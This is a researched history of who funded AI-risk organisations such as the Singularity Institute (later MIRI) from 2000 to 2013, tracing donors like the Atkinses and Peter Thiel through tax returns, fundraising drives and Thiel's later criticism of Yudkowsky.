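# Who paid for AI risk work, 2000 to 2013

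## The organisations, the scale of the money and how it can be traced

Between 2000 and 2013, a small number of people did research, writing and public advocacy about the danger that an AI more capable than humans could destroy or disempower humanity. No such AI existed for them to test. They wrote papers and long essays, argued on mailing lists and blogs, ran an annual conference and, from late 2012, held workshops for mathematicians. Many of them treated AI as one of the existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

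Three organisations did most of this work. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (the Singularity Institute), a US nonprofit devoted wholly to AI, on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' online chronology, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up at Oxford in 2005, studied AI alongside other threats to humanity, as did the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which began at Cambridge in 2012. The two university centres had access to academic funding that the Singularity Institute lacked, but MIRI, in its review of 2014, counted both among the groups with which it was trying to launch a research field.

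Donors to the institute in 2001 and in 2013 were funding rather different projects, though under the same tax number. In the April 2001 notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky gave the institute's long-term purpose as building AI itself, a "seed AI" able to improve its own design until it surpassed humans. He already required that it be a Friendly AI, the institute's name for a smarter-than-human AI whose goals are, and stay, good for people. The organisation spent much of the following decade on conferences and community building, and turned mainly to mathematical research only in 2013.

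The sums were small. According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in its database of nonprofit tax returns, the Singularity Institute had revenue of $914,898 in 2010, and MIRI had $1,722,383 in 2013. Both figures include money other than gifts, such as conference income in 2010 and proceeds from the sale of assets in 2013. In May 2004 *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the Singularity Institute's newsletter, appealed for large donors to match $10,000 in smaller gifts towards Yudkowsky's post. By the time of MIRI's *2013 summer matching challenge* (2013), the ceiling for such a drive had reached $200,000. Later funding was much larger. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a donor list, gives a total of $15.9 million for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which first gave in 2016. That is more than nine times MIRI's revenue for 2013.

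### Charities, gifts and grants

The institute could not offer donors a tax benefit until April 2001. On 8 April, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that it had become a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. A public charity pays no income tax on donations and must get enough of its support from the public. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks this with a formula called the public support test. A private foundation, by contrast, usually gets its money from one person, family or company and faces stricter rules.

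The benefit to the donor is the tax deduction. A US taxpayer who itemises deductions, pays a marginal rate of 35 per cent and gives $10,000 to a public charity owes $3,500 less in income tax, so the gift costs $6,500 after tax. The deduction is worth nothing to someone who pays no US tax.

Charities can also spend unrestricted gifts on anything within their mission, including rent and salaries, but can spend restricted gifts only on the purpose the donor named. This distinction mattered early at the Singularity Institute, because Yudkowsky was both its paid researcher and one of its directors. Yudkowsky (2002) explained in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that only donations released by the donor to a separate Fellowship fund could pay for his post. The institute had adopted this policy without being legally required to. When the donors behind the fellowship withdrew in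 November 2002, he therefore could not draw on the institute's main fund and had to find someone willing to give specifically for the fellowship.

A charity can also earmark its own money. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reported that most of the proceeds from selling its conference would go into a separate fund for a future "Friendly AI team" rather than towards daily operations. Such an earmark is weaker than a donor's restriction because the board that made it can normally undo it.

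The last distinction is between institutional philanthropy, meaning grants by foundations with staff who investigate and compare recipients, and gifts that one wealthy person decides on. In his 2002 appeal, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for expecting little from the large foundations: their fields of interest were too narrow for such an odd project, their funding cycles took many months, and their committee members feared looking foolish to one another. He thought a small foundation controlled by one or two founders was more likely to give, and individuals most likely of all.

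This forecast held for the whole period. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, took a first public look at the subject in June 2010. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the writer reported knowing about the subject from two blogs and from talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) reports that MIRI first applied for grants in late 2013 and received $0 in grants that year, excluding Google Grants. The same accounts list $250,000 from Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. MIRI's contributor lists credit Thiel's support to the Thiel Foundation, which is legally a private foundation, but MIRI evidently did not consider that money an institutional grant.

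### The records and their gaps

Any reconstruction relies mainly on Form 990, the yearly return in which a US nonprofit reports its income, spending, assets and officers' pay to the IRS. ProPublica offers copies of the institute's returns from 2001 onwards but has extracted figures only from 2010, so anyone who wants earlier numbers has to read them off the documents. The smallest charities also disclosed less. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2001) allowed organisations with gross receipts under $100,000 and assets under $250,000 to file a short form, and the IRS (2001) said on the main form that those that normally received no more than $25,000 did not have to file.

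A prospective donor worked through the early returns in *SIAI* (2011), a post on LessWrong, the discussion site that the institute had founded. The post covers 2002 to 2009 and has blanks for 2000 and 2001. The institute filed the short form for 2002, 2003 and 2004, which implies receipts below $100,000 each year. The returns also contained mistakes. The 2006 return opened with a balance of $95,105, although the previous year's figures implied $165,284. Later returns carried the expected values, and the donor concluded that no money was missing and that someone had filled in the form incompletely. An error of that size is a reason to check any early figure against the years on either side.

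Charities report their large donors to the IRS, which normally withholds the names when it releases the returns. The institute's 2009 return was an exception. It included details of major donations for several previous years, and *SIAI* used it to attribute $323,000 of the income for 2007 to three people: Thiel, Robert F. Zahra Jr and Brian Cartmell. The post's figure for Thiel's 2006 gift came instead from a conversation with the institute. Private foundations have to publish the grants they make, so money that passed through one can also be traced that way.

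MIRI's own donor lists supply many of the missing names. *Top Contributors*, which MIRI last updated on 30 April 2026, covers people and organisations that have given $5,000 or more and wish to appear. It does not include Zahra, despite donations of $123,000 in 2007 alone. The list gives lifetime totals without dates, and the totals include matching funds that a person's gift brought in, so they can badly mislead readers about the early years. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped develop Skype, is listed at $1,631,447, but Timelines records $823,000 in grants from him to MIRI in 2020 alone, about half of the total.

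MIRI published a more detailed breakdown of its fundraising for 2013. It covered March 2013 to the end of February 2014, because gifts from the winter drive often arrived as late as February. The items add up to about $1.66 million, including $89,000 of donations in kind, while the Form 990 for calendar 2013 lists contributions of $1,329,419. Neither total is wrong, since they cover different twelve-month periods and MIRI described its own as approximate. MIRI's comparisons with earlier years are less reliable, because staff had spent a lot of time filling gaps in the donor database just before publication, and the 2012 finances were hard to separate from those of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that MIRI was then incubating. Two weeks after publication, MIRI took down its chart of total donations per year at a donor's request.

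Fundraising posts are good evidence of who was giving at a particular moment, but not of how much each person gave. In summer 2013 MIRI named Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev as the joint source of $200,000 in matching money, without saying how much each contributed. The previous winter's drive had a ceiling of $115,000, and the Singularity Institute credited it only to "several major donors".

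Interview notes are better evidence of motives and plans, though they record only what one person said on one day. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky talked with institute staff in February 2011 and posted the conversation to a mailing list that April. When a reader brought up the interview in December 2011, in the comments on *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, someone replied on the institute's behalf that Jasen Murray's answers had not represented its positions well. That may be true, or the institute may have been distancing itself from an awkward interview. Either way, the notes are useful as a record of what a staff member told a potential funder at the time.

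Donors' statements and forum recollections fill some of the remaining gaps, though they can be incomplete or mistaken. In a November 2002 message, Brian Atkins explained why he and Sabine Atkins stopped giving, but he did not say how much they had given. Part of their support was free housing for Yudkowsky, with no stated price. Yudkowsky guessed that he would need $32,000 a year to replace the housing and a $24,000 fellowship, which suggests the housing was worth about $8,000 a year. Recollections may also correct the impression a document gives. *SIAI* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that his 2009 pay looked high because the payroll company had paid his first month of 2010 early, which can be checked against the next year's return. He added only as a belief that his real salary had been roughly constant.

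### Contributors of $500,000 or more

The best guide to the main donors is the list in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* of the twelve contributors who have each given at least half a million dollars since 2000. The table orders them by their earliest gift with a known date and adds their lifetime totals from *Top Contributors*. The dates come mainly from the Timelines chronology and MIRI's posts. Merritt and Schwall may well have given before the drive in which their names appear.

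| Contributor | Earliest gift with a known date | Lifetime total, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel Foundation (Peter Thiel) | Winter 2005–06 | $1,627,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Winter 2010–11 | $1,631,447 |
| Edwin Evans, co-founder of Linc Global | Winter 2010–11 | $639,196 |
| Loren Merritt, developer of video software | Summer 2013 | $750,000 |
| Richard (Rick) Schwall, founder of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | Summer 2013 | $573,730 |
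| Jed McCaleb, creator of the Ripple payment network | About January 2014 | $773,137 |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2016 | $15,925,143 |
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | 2017 | Not listed |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 2017 | $5,411,216 |
| A different anonymous Ethereum investor | 2018 | Not listed |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | February 2019 | $1,101,000 |
| A third anonymous Ethereum investor | 2026 | Not listed |

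Five of the twelve certainly gave before 2014: Thiel, Tallinn, Evans, Merritt and Schwall. All were individuals, though Thiel gave through a foundation. The organisations with grantmaking staff came later, as did the fortunes from the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which did not yet exist.

McCaleb's gift to MIRI may have come just before or just after the end of 2013. MIRI (2014) described it as recent in a notice of 18 January, and in its yearly review placed it in the giving year that had begun in March 2013. The amount is also uncertain, because McCaleb gave in XRP, the currency of the Ripple network. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* put it at roughly $500,000, while MIRI recorded it at $525,000, the value at the time of donation. By 27 March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for about $227,000, a price at which the whole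 holding would have been worth some $900,000. At its value when donated, the gift was the largest single donation in MIRI's history.

A threshold based on lifetime giving is a rough measure of who mattered before 2014. Schwall was a matching donor in 2013 but passed $500,000 only with later gifts. An older copy of MIRI's *Top Contributors* has him at $473,730, and an older copy of its *Transparency and Financials* does not list him. The list of twelve also leaves out the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Blake Borgeson, although *Top Contributors* gives each a total above $500,000. For the early years, the most serious omission is Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supported Yudkowsky's fellowship and housed him until late 2002 but appear on neither list.

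## Brian and Sabine Atkins and the first five years

Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky met on the Extropians' mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would let humans live longer and think better. Both had been posting there for several years by July 2000, when they founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta, Georgia, with Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. Yudkowsky did the research, and the Atkinses gave him an income and a place to live.

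Little evidence survives of where the couple's money came from. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute from that November, describes Brian as an internet entrepreneur. The April 2011 version of Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* describes them both that way. Neither article names a company or says how wealthy they were. The 2005 text also leaves Sabine out of the founding and dates it to 22 July, whereas Timelines gives 27 July.

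The evidence is clearer on what the couple thought they were paying for. In September 2000 a member of the Extropians' list asked whether the institute meant to study the Singularity (the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence by technology) or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, added that the futurist John Smart was already working on the other things, such as spreading the idea, studying it and eventually holding conferences. The institute's chief backer therefore saw outreach as someone else's job. This is consistent with the institute's tax returns, which until 2006 gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

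### What the couple gave

The institute took no donations before its tax exemption, so for the first eight months the founders were its only evident source of money. By 2002 the Atkinses' support consisted of a $24,000 fellowship and free housing on property they owned.

The couple's total is not on record, but it was roughly $72,000 if the fellowship ran from the start at its 2002 rate and the couple paid all of it. No source confirms either assumption. The estimate covers the 27 months from August 2000 to October 2002, with $54,000 for the fellowship and $18,000 for housing at $8,000 a year. It excludes whatever they spent on legal fees, the website or other projects.

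Even if the true figure was several times higher, it would be below the $500,000 threshold for MIRI's list of largest contributors, which would explain why the couple are not on it. They may have chosen to stay off the longer list.

The support ended in November 2002. Brian blamed a long series of personal financial problems and stressed that he and Sabine still thought the institute well worth helping. Both stayed on the board.

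An earlier major donor, whom Yudkowsky did not name, gave enough to continue the fellowship for four months, or $8,000 at the existing rate. After that, Yudkowsky planned to live on his savings until they reached what he called a danger point, and then look for a job that left him some energy for research. He said he would regard this as a failure, because he did not believe the work could be done part-time. The only foundation he mentioned as a good prospect was Ashoka, which supports individual social entrepreneurs, and he had already asked someone to consider nominating him.

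*SIAI*, the 2011 review of the institute's tax returns, found research grants to Yudkowsky in 2002, 2003 and 2004. The surviving posts don't make clear who provided the money between the end of the stopgap in February 2003 and the fundraising drive of summer 2004.

### Research grants, papers and a programming language

The institute recorded Yudkowsky's pay on its returns as grants for AI research, and reported paying him a salary only from 2006. The returns also carried a note that no public funds had gone into the grants, because he was an officer of the charity. This fits the policy on fellowship gifts he described in 2002. "Public funds" probably meant donations to the general fund. It can hardly have meant all money from the public, since in 2004 the institute openly asked supporters to contribute to his pay.

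In the Atkins years the fellowship paid mainly for writing. Yudkowsky released a first version of *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work on how to design an AI with benevolent goals, ten days after the institute announced its tax exemption, and a finished version on 15 June 2001. In April 2002 he circulated a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a book chapter that set out the institute's theory of how to build a mind. For a donor who wanted someone to build a superintelligence, these were preparatory studies. They were also cheap, costing perhaps $32,000 a year including the housing.

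The institute's only software project in these years was Flare, an open-source programming language that it launched on 23 July 2001. Dmitriy Myshkin led its development. Flare borrowed features from Python, Java, Lisp and several other languages, and its designers had the needs of a self-improving AI in mind. Creating a language made some sense for an organisation that expected to start writing such an AI soon, but it was also a large detour, because a new language needs its own tools and documentation before anyone can build much with it.

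The 2005 article *Yudkowsky* says the institute quietly shelved Flare within a year, having decided that inventing a language for the problem only reflected ignorance of its theoretical foundations. Wikipedia's later version gives a gentler explanation, that the institute had turned to Friendly AI. Timelines puts the official cancellation in 2003. These dates are compatible if work stopped well before the announcement. By 2005 the institute tentatively planned to write the AI itself in C++ or Java.

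Flare's cost is undocumented, and so is whether Myshkin was paid. According to the 2005 article, the executive director hired in March 2004 was the institute's second full-time employee, after Yudkowsky, which suggests that Myshkin was never employed full-time. If so, Flare probably relied more on volunteers' time than on donors' money.

Volunteers also did much of the institute's other work. Christian Rovner became volunteer coordinator in September 2002, and the institute was still thanking him among its unpaid helpers in spring 2004.

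### The search for other donors

According to the 2005 article, 2002 was the institute's best year so far, and funding had doubled every year since the founding. The article does not mention that the main donors withdrew in November 2002. The sums were also very small. Receipts in 2002 were below $100,000, so if funding had doubled, receipts in 2001 were below $50,000.

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told readers of the institute's mailing list that it needed an executive director and some extremely bright programmers. He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. In March 2004 the institute appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director. Emerson had worked with John Smart on the first Accelerating Change conference at Stanford. His job included marketing and fundraising, the kind of work that Brian Atkins had been content to leave to Smart. Michael Anissimov, a volunteer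 for the previous two years, became part-time advocacy director in April 2004.

The donor base that Emerson inherited was tiny. The Singularity Institute's newsletter of May 2004 named everyone who had given in March and April, apart from one anonymous donor, and printed the amounts:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Edwin Evans | $7,000 |
| Mikko Rauhala | $1,200 |
| Five monthly donors together | $280 a month |
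| Michael Wilson | $200 |
| Anonymous | $200 |

If the monthly donors all gave in both months, the total was $9,160, and Evans supplied about three-quarters of it. The monthly gifts, the only income the institute could plan around, came to $3,360 a year, or 14 per cent of Yudkowsky's old fellowship. The institute still relied on one or two people after losing the Atkinses. The newsletter also shows that Evans was giving more than six years before the drive of winter 2010–11, his earliest date in the table of large contributors above, so he was a donor before Thiel.

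Wilson gave $200 that spring and joined the institute as an associate researcher on 1 June. He was probably the second of the two confirmed development team members mentioned in the newsletter. The institute told donors that its design for a seed AI was nearly complete but that the theory of Friendliness still needed much work. Its policy was not to start a project that might threaten humanity until it had proved that the result would be good for everyone. A gift in 2004 therefore paid for theory, with no date set to start building the AI.

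The Fellowship Challenge Grant was the first organised attempt to replace the Atkinses' money. The newsletter had announced it as a $10,000 matching drive to pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary". Once large donors had pledged the matching money, supporters would have 90 days to donate enough to claim all of it. Jason Joachim, who was already giving $150 a month, made the first pledge, of $2,000.

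The drive ran from July to October and raised $35,000. The original plan could have produced $20,000 at most, so the institute must either have found more matching money or have received gifts beyond the ceiling. Neither version of the encyclopedia article breaks down the total. The share that came from the matching donors is unknown, as is how much of the $35,000 supporters would have given without a match. The total equaled nearly a year and a half of Yudkowsky's pay at the 2002 rate, or 13 months at the $32,000 a year he thought he needed once he had to pay for his own housing.

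In Emerson's first year, the institute also tried to reach people outside the mailing lists. Two days before the film *I, Robot* was released in July 2004, it opened a website criticising Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a way to make machines moral. It had asked for volunteers to design, write and promote the site, and the technology site Slashdot linked to it. Michael Roy Ames, one of the volunteers, set up a Canadian branch that year so that donors in Canada could claim tax relief. In October the institute announced an advisory board, whose first members were Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. As far as the records show, none of this raised money directly, but having Bostrom on the board may have made the institute easier to recommend to strangers.

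### Reserves and the move to California

According to *SIAI*, the return for 2004 gave a closing balance of $32,445.76. The true sum was a few dollars higher because of an arithmetic error. The balance came from very small surpluses that the institute ran in each year from 2002 to 2004.

How long the money would have lasted depends on what it had to cover. Emerson's pay is unknown, so the third row of the table uses Yudkowsky's pay as an estimate. The last row uses the roughly $72,000 that the institute reported for its programmes in 2005.

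| Yearly spending | Basis | Months covered by $32,446 |
|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | Yudkowsky's fellowship at the 2002 rate | 16 |
| $32,000 | The fellowship with an allowance for housing | 12 |
| $64,000 | Yudkowsky and Emerson at $32,000 each | 6 |
| $72,000 | Programme spending reported for 2005 | 5 |

Five or six months is more realistic, since the institute had two full-time employees by then, but even that may be too high. The summer drive had brought in $35,000, slightly more than the institute's entire year-end balance, and the institute had promised all of that money to Yudkowsky in its newsletter. If much of it was still unspent in December, the institute had very little left for Emerson's pay or anything else. With the same spending but no drive, it would have ended the year about $2,500 short.

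On 2 February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to Silicon Valley, where Yudkowsky settled in Santa Clara and Emerson in Sunnyvale. According to the 2005 article *Yudkowsky*, it moved because dozens of its donors and supporters lived in the area. This was sensible for an organisation with about half a year's money, although it meant paying people to live in one of the most expensive parts of the United States. In August Anissimov also moved to Santa Clara and became the institute's third full-time employee.

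Income rose sharply in 2005. The institute filed the full Form 990 for that year, after three years on the short form, and its reported surplus implies receipts of at least $133,000. The year-end balance is harder to establish because the 2005 and 2006 returns differ by $70,179. That gap is close to the $72,000 of programme spending, and the reviewer suspected that whoever prepared the accounts had not deducted all of those costs. If so, the institute finished 2005 with about $95,000. The later returns, however, support the higher figure of $165,284.

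Either sum would have covered more than a year of programme spending at the 2005 level, compared with five months a year earlier. Some of the improvement may have come in late December, since Thiel's first offer to match donations opened on the 20th.

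## Peter Thiel's support and its end

Peter Thiel made a fortune from PayPal, which eBay bought in 2002, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He began giving to the Singularity Institute while Tyler Emerson was its executive director. Timelines lists Thiel's arrival as a donor and endorser among the main events of Emerson's tenure. The institute's move to California probably helped, since it brought the staff to the region where Thiel lived and invested.

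Thiel's first gift matched donations to the drive that opened on 20 December 2005, up to $100,000. On 13 February 2006, six days before the drive closed, he joined the institute's board of advisors. Advisors lend a charity their names and opinions but, unlike directors, have no legal control over its budget.

The first Singularity Summit followed on 13 May at Stanford University. The institute created it with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the author of the bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. Through the Summit, Thiel later met the founders of DeepMind, an AI company he invested in.

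Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI head Sam Altman, dates Thiel's funding to 2005 and the Summit to 2006, and says the conference grew over the next six years. The passage is quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*. The other evidence agrees, though it puts the start of the funding in the last two weeks of 2005, and *SIAI*, the 2011 review of the institute's tax returns, places the first gift in 2006.

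Yudkowsky had already been the institute's researcher for about five years when Thiel arrived, so Gizmodo overstates the case in taking the book to mean that Thiel helped him get his start. His pay did rise after that. According to *SIAI*, officers' compensation jumped in 2006, the same year large donations increased sharply. By early 2011 Yudkowsky was earning about $80,000, compared with his $24,000 fellowship in 2002.

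### The gifts and Thiel's share of income

The table sets Thiel's gifts of known size beside the institute's income for the same period, where a comparison is possible.

| Period | Thiel's gift | Institute's income | Thiel's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2005–06 | $100,000 | – | – |
| 2007 | $125,000 | At least $323,000 in donations | At most 39% |
| Year to February 2011 | $250,000 | $500,000 to $700,000 | 36% to 50% |
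| March 2013 to February 2014 | $250,000 | About $1.66 million in donations | 15% |
| Calendar 2014 | $250,000, possibly the same grant | – | – |
| Lifetime total | $1,627,000 | – | – |

The first drive reached its ceiling, so Thiel presumably paid the full $100,000. In 2007 he was the largest donor, giving $2,000 more than Robert Zahra. The $323,000 in the table covers only the three largest donors, so Thiel gave at most 39 per cent of all donations that year. He had offered $200,000 of the $400,000 in matching money for the 2007 drive. The remaining $75,000 of his offer must either have arrived in another year or gone unclaimed.

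The highest estimate of Thiel's share comes from Karnofsky's interview with institute staff for GiveWell in February 2011. They told him that the institute had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which would be 36 to 50 per cent. These were rough spoken estimates, and the totals look low. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, wrote to Karnofsky afterwards that gross receipts had been $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher for 2010. The institute's return for 2010 showed revenue of $914,898. If all of Thiel's $250,000 arrived in that calendar year, it made up 27 per cent of revenue. Both calculations could be about right if the staff were counting only donations and not conference income.

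Even 27 per cent would have been hard to replace. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year, and its four full-time employees earned roughly $226,000 between them. Thiel's gift of about $250,000 could have covered all four salaries. Without it, by the staff's estimates, the institute would have run a deficit of $50,000 to $250,000.

Three years later Thiel gave the same sum, $250,000, but it mattered much less because MIRI had found other donors. It was about 15 per cent of what MIRI raised between March 2013 and February 2014, and less than half the value of Jed McCaleb's gift of cryptocurrency.

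MIRI may have received one grant of $250,000 in 2013 and 2014 rather than two. The Thiel Foundation's *Form 990-PF* (2015), the private-foundation counterpart of the Form 990, lists a payment of that size to MIRI in calendar 2014. Thiel was matching donations to MIRI in the winter of 2013–14, so the foundation could have made the payment in January or February, before MIRI's fundraising year ended. The gifts in the table add up to $725,000 if there was one grant and $975,000 if there were two, which leaves $902,000 or $652,000 of the lifetime total for gifts in other years.

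MIRI's donor list gives Thiel's lifetime total as $1,627,000, but it counts matching funds, so he may have paid less. Inside Philanthropy's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile for people seeking grants, gives exactly the same figure. Inside Philanthropy probably took it from MIRI, in which case the profile doesn't independently confirm the total.

Thiel's name had some value apart from his money. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky, a potential funder, complained that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission and its ability to carry it out. The staff said their two biggest endorsers were probably Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky replied that he already knew about Thiel, and that a conversation with Tallinn might do more to change his mind.

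### A small part of Thiel's giving

The institute was so small that one donor's modest gift could more than double its resources. Thiel's first $100,000 would have covered almost 17 months of programme spending at the 2005 rate of $72,000 a year, and the match brought in another $100,000 from other people.

Thiel gave much more to other causes. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation for research into postponing ageing, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006). That was 35 times his gift to the Singularity Institute the previous winter. In April 2008 he pledged $500,000 to the new Seasteading Institute, which aimed to build self-governing communities at sea. That was four times what he had given the Singularity Institute in 2007.

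The pattern was similar in 2014, when the Thiel Foundation paid just under $8 million in grants. MIRI's $250,000 was the ninth-largest grant and about 3 per cent of the total. The SENS Foundation, which works on ageing, received $600,000, and Leverage Research, a nonprofit in Oakland, received $400,000. MIRI received slightly more than the Seasteading Institute, which got $216,983.

The sums Thiel gave are weak evidence that he never considered AI the most important cause, because they also depended on how much each recipient could use. A gift of $3.5 million would have paid for 48 years of the institute's programmes at the 2005 rate. As late as February 2011, the staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for substantially more money. They expected to need several million dollars a year only once they had the theory and the team to build a Friendly AI.

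A charity that relied on Thiel alone could also have lost its status as a public charity, because only a small part of a very large donor's giving counts towards the public support test. A matching grant reduced this risk by bringing in smaller donors along with his money.

The institute's limited needs explain Thiel's restraint better in 2006 than in 2014. By then MIRI was running regular workshops, had hired new researchers and was trying to raise more money. The Thiel Foundation's charitable spending, including administration, rose from about $5.2 million in 2010 to $11.2 million in 2014. Thiel was a dependable donor, but the foundation's 2014 grant to MIRI was no larger than his own gift in 2010.

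Thiel's personal role in the later gifts is hard to judge. In 2014 the foundation had a full-time chief executive and reported that Thiel worked about two hours a week as its chairman. The repeated gifts of $250,000 look more like a standing commitment than the result of a fresh assessment each year.

The foundation also helped MIRI unintentionally, through its fellowship for young people. In 2014 it paid $29,167 to Vitalik Buterin, who has since given MIRI more than three times as much as Thiel did.

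### The end of the giving

Timelines puts the end of Thiel's support in 2015, which fits the other records. The foundation was still donating in 2014, and MIRI now lists it as a past contributor, meaning it has given less than $500 in the past five years.

Thiel explained his disillusionment in a talk at the Oxford Union, which the blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) partly transcribes. He recalled that in about 2003 people still expected AI to turn out well, though they thought it was somewhat dangerous and that its builders would have to work hard to make it friendly. He remembered the Singularity Institute as an "accelerationist" group that wanted faster progress with a little care.

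Thiel said that by 2015 the people he had known no longer seemed to be "pushing the AI thing as fast as before". He said the project had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", and he thought its outlook had shifted from transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology, to something "Luddite". To support this, he read a passage from Yudkowsky's April 2022 post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy. In the passage, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI's goals match human ones) and should aim to die with slightly more dignity.

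Thiel had good reason to think that he was paying for an attempt to build an AI. The institute stated on its tax returns for 2007 to 2009 that its purpose was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Its director of research, Ben Goertzel, led work on OpenCog, an open-source project to build such a system. OpenCog began in 2008 with a grant from the institute, and Google funded 11 interns to work on it that summer. A speaker biography of Thiel published by SMU, a university in Dallas, also describes him as funding the institute's "artificial intelligence research".

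But the institute had moved away from that work well before 2015. It gave OpenCog less priority after Emerson left in early 2009, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. That year the institute rewrote its stated purpose to put the theory of safe AI first. In the 2013 version, the purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a good effect, and the institute would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary". Thiel gave $250,000 around the time of the 2010 change and at least another $250,000 after the 2013 one.

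The institute was already reluctant to speed up AI in the year it relied most on Thiel. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky suggested that it prove its ability by producing patents or commercial software. The staff answered that publishing knowledge useful for building a general AI could be dangerous, because someone might use it to build an unfriendly one first. They still hoped to build a Friendly AI eventually, but their position was more cautious than the "accelerationist" one Thiel remembered.

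MIRI gave a different account of its change of direction, describing its turn to mathematics in 2013 as a move away from public outreach. In 2015, the year of Thiel's disappointment, it held six introductory workshops on topics such as decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty, and a conference with the Cambridge centre. The institute was doing much more technical research than when Thiel arrived, so the comparison with Burning Man is hard to accept as a description of the work. But none of this work was an attempt to build an AI, and a donor who wanted one could reasonably have lost interest.

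"Luddite" describes MIRI's later positions much better than its positions in 2015. In March 2023, two months after Thiel's talk appeared on the blog, Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, which produce advanced AI models. In May 2024 MIRI published a strategy of persuading the major powers to halt development of the most advanced systems. Thiel was speaking almost eight years after the events he described and knew of Yudkowsky's 2022 post, so he may have attributed the later pessimism to the earlier period.

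Journalists disagree about how much Yudkowsky's views have changed. In a review of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the New Statesman (2025) reported that he had dramatically changed his mind since the early 2000s, while Gizmodo reported that he had been saying basically the same thing for decades. Both are partly right. Between 2000 and 2003, before Thiel gave anything, Yudkowsky came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. But in 2000 he wanted the institute to build a superintelligence, and in 2025 he wanted an international treaty to stop everyone from building one. The reason he gave in *The Atlantic* that year was the practical one that, with current methods, nobody has enough control over how a smart AI will turn out.

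### Thiel's later attacks

Thiel's criticism became harsher after the Oxford talk, though he did not dismiss the danger. In August 2024 he discussed AI on Joe Rogan's podcast, in an interview excerpted in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). He said he disliked both the "luddites" and the effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, but he thought they were "winning the arguments". He said he would probably want to become a Luddite too if the best story AI companies could offer ended with humans going to the glue factory like horses.

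Some advocates of regulation wanted global controls on computing power, which Thiel thought sounded even worse than the risks they were meant to prevent. He argued that regulators had been very effective at stopping progress in medicine, and that they would do the same to AI once people saw that it could affect the physical world. He thought the public worried about AI's equivalent of Dr Strangelove, the mad scientist in Stanley Kubrick's film, and overlooked the power of its equivalent of the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

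Thiel used the same pair in a series of closed lectures on the Antichrist in September 2025. Gizmodo based its report on recordings that *The Washington Post* obtained. In the opening lecture, on 15 September, Thiel said that the Antichrist of the 17th or 18th century would have been an evil scientist like Strangelove. He said the Antichrist of the 21st century was "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer." He was naming Yudkowsky as an example of the type, not as the Antichrist himself.

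*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Thiel's reasoning. He expects the Antichrist to promise peace and safety while creating a stagnant global state, and he considers AI the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. On these premises, anyone who persuades governments to halt AI together helps bring that state about. The New Statesman quotes him more bluntly as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist". He has also said that the Antichrist would probably appear to be a great philanthropist, even an effective altruist. Thiel spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, while he was still giving to MIRI.

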